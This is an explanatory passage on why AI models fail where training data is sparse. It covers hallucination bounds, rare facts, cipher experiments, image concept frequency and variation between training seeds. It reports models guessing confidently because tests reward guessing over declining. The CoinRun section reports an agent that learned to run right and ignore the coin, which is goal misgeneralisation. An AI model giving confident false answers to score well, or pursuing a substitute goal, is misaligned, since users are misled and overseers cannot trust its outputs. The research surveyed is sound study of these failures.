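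Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves. They found that people who had the relevant text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text, chose 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained the model again. The deletions removed about 30% of the collection. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but only a little on those that had few, which the first model had mostly got wrong.

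The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general, so some of the loss may not have been caused by the missing facts. A comparison with questions whose documents were left in place would have separated the two effects. But a slight general decline is unlikely to explain the large losses on well-documented questions, so the experiment is still good evidence that removing a fact from the training data removes it from the model.

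The same figures show that the theorem leaves out many errors on facts that were in the training data. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of the documents they had counted as relevant, a third contained enough to answer the question. Ten relevant documents would therefore state the answer about three times on average, yet BLOOM got three in four questions with that many documents wrong. Models of that period forgot or never learned much of what was in their training data.

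Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM model, to do well on rare facts without help. They extrapolated from 2022 models, and developers have since changed much else about training. The researchers also counted the documents relevant to each question in five text collections that different groups had assembled in different ways. The rankings of questions by count agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in the others. Someone who cannot see a company's training data could therefore make a fair guess at which facts are rare in it by counting relevant documents in a public collection.

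### Statements outside the training data

If calibrated models must hallucinate, giving up calibration might prevent it. Das and Srivastava (2026) examined this possibility in *Innovation*, a preprint from May 2026, using the framework of Kalai and Vempala. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Every training statement in the framework is true, so any false statement must come from outside the training data, and a model that hallucinates must innovate. The converse, that a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, is harder to show. It holds because true statements are a tiny fraction of all the statements a model could make, and the framework assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

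Giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops producing statements it hasn't seen. More data alone isn't enough either. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakens as the training set grows, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava derive bounds that don't weaken with more data, so a model that still produces unseen statements after training on a huge collection still hallucinates. Kalai and Vempala also note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection becomes.

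This near-equivalence depends heavily on the assumption about unseen statements. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays and lunches, but applying it to everything a chatbot says would rule out generalisation. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic produces sums that appear nowhere in its training data, and those sums are much more likely to be true than other unseen sums. The framework also defines a fact as anything that the source might contain, so if the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination.

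### What the counts don't predict

The theorem uses counts from the training data to predict how many birthdays a base model will get wrong, but it can't predict which dates the model will give. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

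The predicted error rate also applies only if users ask about people in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. Suppose people whose birthdays are missing from the training data account for 20% of the birthday mentions in the source but half of users' questions, because users rarely need to ask about famous people. A calibrated base model that always gave a date would then be wrong about half the time. Kalai and colleagues admit the assumption is unrealistic and expect even higher error rates where it fails. But the error rate could be lower if most users ask about celebrities.

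Because the theorem sets only a minimum for errors, a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee few of them. For example, few titles of books and articles should be singletons, since authors and publishers list them in many places. Yet made-up references have been one of the best-known failures of chatbots. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database. Chatbots also miscount letters and make mistakes on unfamiliar tasks for other reasons, which counting facts doesn't capture.

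### Declining to answer

Few people use a base model as a chatbot. Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", and a model that gives that answer to every question makes no errors. It is also badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because the training source does contain answers. This miscalibration makes δ large enough to cancel the singleton rate, so the theorem no longer implies a minimum error rate. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, showed a related loss of calibration. The probabilities it gave on multiple-choice questions matched its results closely before post-training and less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums, and decline everything else.

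How often a chatbot gets facts wrong can depend more on how often it declines to answer than on how much it knows. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. When they told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, its wrong answers rose to 76.7%, while its correct answers rose only to 21.8%.

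That instruction nearly quadrupled the number of false answers without any change to the training data or the model. Counts of rare facts may help predict which questions a chatbot can't answer correctly, but they couldn't have predicted this increase.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to get four leading models from late 2025 and the months before to decline to answer more often. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave no answer if they didn't. The rates of wrong answers below are calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

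| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut wrong answers by a third to about two thirds, but every model also lost some correct answers. These figures are for older models, since all four companies have released newer ones. SimpleQA's questions are also hard, so its error rates don't measure how often these models are wrong in everyday use.

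### Grading that rewards guessing

A developer who looked only at the share of correct answers would reject the check, because it lowers that share for all four models. A test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else never rewards a model for declining to answer. If a model with no information about the birthdays of 365 people guesses every one, it will on average get one right and give 364 wrong answers, yet it will score higher than if it had declined every time and scored zero.

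Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests of language models, covering subjects such as mathematics, software repair and expert-level science. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave a little. They argue that developers use such scores to choose among models and training methods, and so end up with models that guess. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models under different grading schemes. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was lower than o4-mini's, so developers evidently don't choose by accuracy alone.

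One proposed remedy for guessing is to subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, only when it is more than 75% likely.

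When the question stated the scoring rule, using two answers instead of one improved the score of all four models at every penalty tried, including zero. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero when it answered only once, so it would have done better by declining all 4,326 questions.

### Search

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, so they may find the town engineer's birthday even if it is on only one page and the underlying model never retained it. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that giving a model retrieved documents made its accuracy depend less on how often a fact had appeared in training. Some dependence remained because the retrieval system did a little worse on rare facts.

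Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination but don't regard it as a complete solution. Some birthdays aren't published anywhere, and when a search finds nothing useful, a model that has learned to guess may still guess. Search also makes errors harder to predict from the training data. Predicting an error about the town engineer would require knowing what the search tool will return on the day a user asks, which the training data doesn't include.

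## Unfamiliar tasks and inputs

Unlike birthdays, many skills follow a rule. Sorting any list of words takes a single rule, as does decoding any message in a simple cipher, so a system that has learned the rule should do as well on unusual inputs as on common ones. Experiments since 2023 have found that language models often do worse on unusual inputs, although the gap is smaller in newer models. Rarity in the training data therefore helps predict failures at skills too, but less reliably than for facts.

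### Predictions from next-word training

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, proposed working out a language model's weaknesses from the task that developers trained it to do. Biologists reason about animals in a similar way. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that store thousands of seeds each year, do better in tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. For a language model, that task is mostly next-word prediction, also known as autoregression. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected the statistics of Internet text to affect a model's accuracy even when a task has one right answer and probability should make no difference. They made three predictions:

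- Models do better at tasks that Internet text often illustrates than at rarer tasks of the same complexity.
- Models do better when the correct output is a probable piece of text.
- Models sometimes do better when the input is a probable piece of text, but this matters less than the output.

The prediction about outputs comes from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(output) is how probable the output is as a piece of text, whatever the input. P(input | output) is how probable the input would be if that output were correct. In a cipher with a known key, only one output fits a given message, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other output, and P(output) should not matter. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly zero, so wrong outputs remain possible, and common ones have an advantage.

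Suppose the correct decoding of a sentence ends with "a bridge of their owl". A model may process the cipher well enough to treat the coded text as 20 times more probable if the last word is "owl" than if it is "own". If "own" is 1,000 times more common in that position, the model will still give "own" 50 times the probability of "owl". If it processed the cipher better, the factor of 20 might rise to a million, and the model would get the word right. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave much as if it did this calculation, not that models actually carry it out.

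The researchers expected the input to matter mainly in tasks where a model needs to have been trained on that particular input, such as giving a person's birthday. GPT-4 gave the correct date for 99% of the public figures in the group mentioned most on web pages, and for 23% of those in the group mentioned least.

### Decoding ciphers with GPT-4

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The best-known version is rot-13, a shift of 13, which people on online forums use to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sentences in rot-13, told them the shift and asked for the original text.

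One test of GPT-4 used three sets of coded sentences. The first set came from 100 sentences on a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The second replaced some of their words with grammatical but improbable ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). The third shuffled the words of the second ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). The coded versions were about equally improbable in all three sets. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones, although the rule was the same for both. Trouble with individual letters is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

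The errors also took the form the theory predicts. The researchers changed one word in each news sentence to an improbable word with similar spelling and encoded the result. When decoding it, both models gave the original, more probable sentence more often than the correct, altered one. For example, GPT-4 turned "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". With a shift of 10, a largely unfamiliar cipher, its answers sometimes had almost nothing to do with the message. It decoded a sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

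The rarity of the cipher itself mattered even more. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with each of the other 22 shifts. The three shifts it could handle are the most common in C4, a large public collection of web text. It scored 2% with a shift of 2, although a person who can move letters back by one place and by three places can surely move them back by two.

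Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Common task | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare task | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of several words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

To check whether reverse order is simply harder, the researchers also had GPT-4 sort numbers. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, so reversing the order made little difference when both orders were common in text.

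The probability of the input had a weaker effect. When GPT-4 encoded English text in rot-13, its accuracy was 21% for ordinary sentences and 11% for shuffled ones. Improbable inputs made no statistically significant difference when it reversed word order, formed acronyms or translated into Pig Latin, which moves the first consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay". Rot-13 also allows a direct comparison of inputs with outputs, because shifting each letter 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet both encodes and decodes. GPT-4 was correct 51% of the time when an ordinary English sentence was the output and 21% of the time when it was the input.

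McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks at which models would make mistakes, so these scores don't measure everyday accuracy. They claim only that some kinds of task or answer are harder for a language model than others. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, October 2024), extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found that all three kinds of probability affected accuracy.

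### Models trained to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Task rarity had much less effect than in the earlier tests. GPT-4 had joined the second letters of words correctly only 3% of the time, and o1 did so 99.9% of the time. Across five pairs of tasks, o1 scored about as well on the rare version as on the common one.

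Such high scores can hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", which forced it to compare later letters, and it sorted them into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. They also compared a common shift, 13, with a rarer one, 12. o1 did about equally well on both when the sentences were probable, but did better on the common shift when they were less probable. Its hidden working was sometimes longer on rare tasks than on common ones, even when its accuracy was nearly the same.

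The probability of the output still had a large effect on o1's accuracy. On shift ciphers, accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model still generates its reasoning word by word, so it still favours common text. It may also choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers look.

A later result supports the finding that rare ciphers have become easier. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested 18 models on all 25 shifts, mainly to compare ways of writing instructions. When simply asked to reason step by step, OpenAI's o3-mini decoded between 93.6% and 98.4% of words, depending on its reasoning setting. GPT-4o decoded 79.5% and the largest Llama 3.1 model 44%. A model that could handle only the three common shifts would have scored at most 12%. But the words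 all came from the most probable group, so the result doesn't show how well o3-mini handles improbable answers.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) did vary the answers, using 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it decoded all the English texts at a shift of 3, 80% at 6 and 68% at 9. For the nonsense texts, the figures were 28%, 40% and 32%, so the common shift gave no advantage. Musawi and Lu think that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of common English words. But the scores could also mean that it decoded some letters and guessed the rest of a familiar word, which would help with English but not with nonsense.

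Reasoning in steps didn't always help. QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason, decoded none of the nonsense texts. It often rejected its own answer because the result wasn't English, then reached its length limit before giving a final answer. This fits McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that a model may judge a line of reasoning by the plausibility of its answer. Musawi and Lu also tried DeepSeek-R1, but on only one text. It decoded the text correctly but failed in all five attempts to encode it, and in four of those its only mistake was swapping two neighbouring letters. *CipherBank* (2025) found that all the models it analysed, including DeepSeek-R1, often got names wrong and made reasoning errors on two other ciphers, Vigenère and Swap-Pairs.

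For models up to early 2025, training in reasoning removed most of the drop in performance on rare tasks, but much of the drop remained when the correct answer was improbable. Companies have since released much stronger models, which may have reduced the remaining drop.

### Rare concepts in images

Like language models, models trained on images with captions are more accurate on things that appear more often in their training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied these models in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. One such model, CLIP, measures how well an image matches a piece of text, and can classify a photograph by comparing it with the name of each possible category. Researchers had called this "zero-shot" because CLIP needs no labelled examples made for the test. Udandarao and colleagues asked how many examples of each category were already in its training data.

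They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 existing tests. For each concept they searched the captions of up to 400 million training pairs and used another model to search the images. A pair counted if the concept turned up in both. They then compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP models and with the quality of pictures from 24 image generators. The relation was roughly log-linear:

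accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of training pairs that contain the concept, and a and b are constants that differ between models and tests. Every tenfold increase in n adds b to the accuracy. If b were 10 percentage points, going from 100 examples of a concept to 1,000 would add 10 points, and the next 10 points would require 9,000 more examples. For over two thirds of the concepts, n was almost negligible compared with the size of the datasets.

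Models might do well on common concepts just because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a dataset of 200 million and tested models trained on the rest. Accuracy fell considerably but still rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. The relation also held for models trained on 30 million artificial image-caption pairs with a different mix of concepts. Since a different mix makes different concepts rare, this makes it less likely that models do badly on rare concepts only because those concepts are hard to recognise. A more direct test would remove one concept's examples and retrain, as Kandpal and colleagues did with facts.

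Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. Some of this gap may exist because some rare concepts are hard to distinguish from similar ones, as a wormsnake is from other small snakes. Among the larger models, though, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet accuracy rose.

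The published trend lines average accuracy across all concepts of similar frequency, and the researchers dropped groups with very few concepts. The lines can therefore predict average accuracy for a large group of rare objects, but they are of little use for predicting whether a model will recognise a wormsnake in particular.

### Success where examples are missing

The main objection to predicting failures from gaps in the training data is that models often succeed on inputs that fall in those gaps. A message in a shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, can be new even though the training data included everything needed to decode it. There are about 200 billion ways to combine a seven-letter string with one of the 25 shifts (25 × 26⁷). No training set contains them all, but 650 pairings of a letter with its replacement (25 × 26) are enough to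 decode any of them. Whether a message falls into a gap depends on whether the engineer counts whole messages or letter pairings. Likewise, a self-driving car's training recordings may include few pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block, but thousands crossing elsewhere and thousands of obstacles in the middle of a block.

Outsiders can't check what a commercial model's training data contained, so it is hard to show that the model has combined familiar parts. Invented tasks reduce this problem. McCoy and colleagues invented Boar Etruscan, which is Pig Latin with "uv" in place of "ay". GPT-4 put 13% of sentences into Boar Etruscan correctly, compared with 39% for Pig Latin. The change is trivial for anyone who understands the rule, so the drop suggests that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar forms. But 13% is still well above zero for a language that the researchers had only just invented.

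More recent evidence favours the objection. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) draws on tasks resembling invented languages to argue that models use meaning to form abstractions, rather than only repeating patterns in their training text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions a general-purpose OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Because the problem was open, its solution can't have been in the training data, though the methods may have been. But one success doesn't show how often a model fails on such problems, and the essay describes the science of AI reasoning as far from settled.

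Learned systems can also fail on inputs whose parts are all familiar. Marcus's 1998 networks were trained on both binary digits but still failed on odd numbers. GPT-4o shows a similar weakness. Musawi and Lu asked it to write a table pairing every letter with its replacement and then give the encoded or decoded text. The tables were all correct, but at a shift of 6, only 10% of its answers for English text were right, and none were right for nonsense text.

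Musawi and Lu conclude that models like GPT-4o do not generalise on this task. Their scoring is harsh, however, because one wrong letter makes a whole answer wrong. If a model gets each letter right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets a 12-letter text entirely right 54% of the time and a 24-letter text only 29% of the time. The model would then fail more often on longer texts even though every step was equally familiar. A low score may therefore mean that a model has learned the rule but sometimes misapplies it.

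GPT-4o was much more reliable when Musawi and Lu asked it to write a program for the cipher. Every program gave the right result for every shift, on nonsense as well as English. Such programs are common in web text. A chatbot that fails on rare ciphers when it works out the answer in words may therefore have no trouble with them if it can run code.

### Measuring distance from the training data

There is no single measure of how far an input is from a system's training data, although people often say that systems fail on inputs that are far from it. One simple measure is the share of an input's words that also appear together in some training text. Another is the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network uses to represent texts or images. Schmidt and colleagues used such distances to identify corner cases in driving. A third measure is the probability that a language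 model assigns to the text.

These measures can give different results for the same inputs. Suppose the training data contains the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Shuffling it gives "Are bridge own they of a building now their?", which has the same words but is very improbable text. "Have the locals started constructing a bridge for themselves?" shares only two words with the original but is ordinary English. Word overlap places the shuffled sentence closer to the original, while a model gives the paraphrase a higher probability. With embeddings, the result depends on the network. The simplest method averages the numbers for each word, so it ignores word order and treats the shuffled sentence as identical to the original. A network that takes account of order may place the paraphrase closer.

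Probability also needs an adjustment for length. If each word of an ordinary 20-word sentence has a probability of 1/50 given the words before it, the whole sentence has a probability of about 10⁻³⁴. A bizarre three-word phrase, with a probability of one in a million per word, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. The phrase therefore looks far more probable than the sentence unless we divide by length, which can be done in several ways.

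Counting examples of a task can also mispredict how well a model performs it. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift cipher in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents from C4. People mostly use rot-13 in forum posts, whereas shifts of 1 and 3 usually appear in texts that explain how ciphers work. A model may learn more from one such text than from many coded messages, and if so, counting them equally will rank the shifts in the wrong order.

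How often a concept is counted in image training data depends on whether researchers search the captions or the images. Udandarao and colleagues found that in 5% to 36% of training pairs, depending on the dataset, the image and its caption had none of the studied concepts in common. A search of captions alone could therefore make a concept look well covered when few of the images show it. In their experiment, deleting the 50 million pairs with the most similar images lowered accuracy, but frequency still predicted accuracy among the remaining concepts, which suggests that similarity and frequency matter separately.

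An engineer could reasonably choose whichever measure best predicts a system's errors on a test, but the prediction would then depend on the test results as well as the training data.

### How well gaps locate failures

Even a good measure of rarity can miss most failures, because common inputs outnumber rare ones. Suppose o1 receives 1,000 coded messages, of which 900 have highly probable answers and 100 have highly improbable ones. At the accuracies McCoy and colleagues measured, it would fail on about 72 of the 900 and 53 of the 100. A warning limited to messages with improbable answers would miss 72 of the 125 failures and cover 47 messages that o1 decodes correctly.

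Knowing where a system is most likely to fail is not enough reason to trust it elsewhere. In this example, improbable answers are more than six times as likely to be wrong as the others, so rarity does identify higher risk, but the others are still wrong 8% of the time. GPT-4 failed on 49% of ordinary news sentences in the most common cipher, so knowing that shuffled sentences were harder was no reason to trust it with ordinary ones.

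Small changes to a familiar question can also cause failures. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday problems about cause and effect to 142 people and 46 language models. Minor changes in wording often led both groups to the wrong answer, and they tended to make similar errors. People averaged 71%, so this fragility isn't unique to learned systems. But it means a system can fail on an input that is, by almost any measure, very close to one it handles well.

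The way a user asks for an answer can matter more than the rarity of the task. In the test by Chen and colleagues, o3-mini decoded 98.4% of words at its highest reasoning setting, but its score fell to 24.6% when it was instructed to identify a strategy before solving the problem. The researchers attributed the drop to incorrectly formatted answers. The ciphers were the same in both cases, so a list of rare shifts would not have predicted the drop.

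## Different failures from the same training data

Two systems trained on the same examples can fail on different inputs. When they do, the training data alone is not enough to predict where either one will fail. The four-step argument for trust depends on predicting failures from gaps in the data, so it matters how often systems trained on the same data fail differently, and what else an engineer would need to know to predict their failures.

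### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose some pedestrian crossings have warning lights that flash whenever somebody crosses. Developers train a simple braking system on recordings of human drivers at these crossings. The system receives two numbers: x₁ is 1 if a person is in the road and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the lights are flashing and 0 otherwise. It calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and brakes if the result is at least 0.5. Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ until the result is 1 whenever the driver braked and 0 otherwise.

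In these recordings x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. With weights of 1 and 0, the system brakes for people, and with weights of 0 and 1, it brakes for flashing lights. Both rules are right in every recording and would still be right in a million more from the same crossings. But when someone crosses in the middle of a block, where there are no lights, the system brakes under the first rule and not under the second.

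Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the error. Because the two inputs are always equal during training, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the system brakes for the person midblock. If they start at −0.1 and 0.3, they end at 0.3 and 0.7, and the system does not brake for that person.

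A problem is underspecified when many different models fit the training data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person at first infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Values of β = 0.3 and D = 10 fit the early counts as well as β = 0.7 and D = 2, because both give a rate of 0.2. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 4.5%.

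D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural problem, in which the rule that best fits the training data is wrong for the system's intended use. Developers can tell the two apart by training the same system several times. A structural problem should give every copy the same defect, while underspecification can give the copies different defects.

### Retraining with different random seeds

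Changing the random seed changes the starting weights and the other random choices in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image-recognition network ResNet-50, varying only the seed. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
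|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies differed about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was little help in choosing a copy that would do well on distorted ones. A larger network, first trained on about 300 million images, also varied much more between seeds on some distortions than on ordinary images.

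But much of the damage didn't depend on the seed. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from each other, so someone who had tested one copy could usually have predicted another's accuracy to within about five points. Answers to individual images were harder to predict. Two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones, although many of the ObjectNet disagreements were probably between two wrong answers.

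D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a system that looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They made ten versions that differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning. The versions varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration for the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration for the new one. A hospital with the new camera could have received either version, and the standard test wouldn't have shown which would work better there.

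The differences between copies can be much larger in language tasks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final part of the network. On new examples from the same source, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

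The researchers then used sentence pairs designed to catch models that assume a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, while random guessing would give 50%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis in which the copies fell into two groups. One had learned to use sentence structure with some success, while the other mostly ignored word order.

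Even here, some failures were the same in every copy. None scored above 4% on questions about passives, such as whether "the student was stopped by the doctor" implies "the student stopped the doctor". Of the 9,815 examples in the ordinary test, all 100 copies got the same 526 wrong, about a third of a typical copy's errors. Some of those 526 may have been mislabeled.

Some variation between seeds comes from luck in the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 points if the supply of similar questions were unlimited. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its copies did differ in quality. Such luck can't plausibly explain a range from 0% to 66%.

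### Newer and larger language models

BERT is small and old, so these results might have been peculiar to early models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated all of pretraining with ten seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Overall accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, with two outliers among the largest models, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate. It was about 0.5 on the two tests they focused on, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a test with four equally popular options, two models with that level of agreement would give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Another copy's results were therefore a much better guide to how often a model would fail than to which questions it would get wrong.

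Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested somewhat larger models. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters, and replaced the final layers of each with random weights. They then trained each copy on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the mixture was multiple-choice questions, the copies split into two groups. One scored almost zero because it never learned the required answer format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When the share of multiple-choice questions was over 20%, nearly all the copies learned the format. A model three times as large learned it with a share of 10%.

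This suggests that seeds matter most when a model has barely enough data or capacity to learn a skill. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) also found that copies of larger models trained with different seeds became more alike late in training, while copies of smaller models didn't. The copies agreed more reliably about frequent words than about rare ones. Rarity in the training data may therefore help engineers predict where copies will differ, even when they can't predict which copy will be wrong.

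Most outcomes may not depend much on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained small language models with three seeds each and measured how well they learned various points of grammar under different conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seeds was 0.020 in the median case and at most 0.160 in nine cases out of ten. But three seeds can easily miss a rare outcome. If one training run in 500 turns out strangely, the chance of seeing such a run among three is about 0.6%. Repeating the training of the largest commercial models dozens of times would be too expensive, so these results can only suggest how much such models depend on the seed.

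### CoinRun

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles.

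This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that ignores the coin may still pick it up by accident, so Langosco and colleagues compared how often their agent got the coin with how often a character would pass through an invisible one. In a later repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, while a program that only moved or jumped right at random got it in 56%.

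Someone who inspected the training levels beforehand could have noticed that the coin was always at the right-hand end and warned that the agent might learn either to get the coin or to run right, since both would earn the same reward. That warning would have prevented most of the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

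But she couldn't have known from the levels alone that the agent would run right, or exactly what it would learn about the right-hand end, where there was always a wall. The agent had one component that chose its actions and another that estimated how much reward lay ahead. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to see what each had learned. The estimated reward was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran on through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

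Adding a few varied examples doesn't always solve the problem. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent with cheese always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When they then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

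In another of their games, which contained only familiar objects, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Checking the training data only for missing objects would not have revealed this problem.

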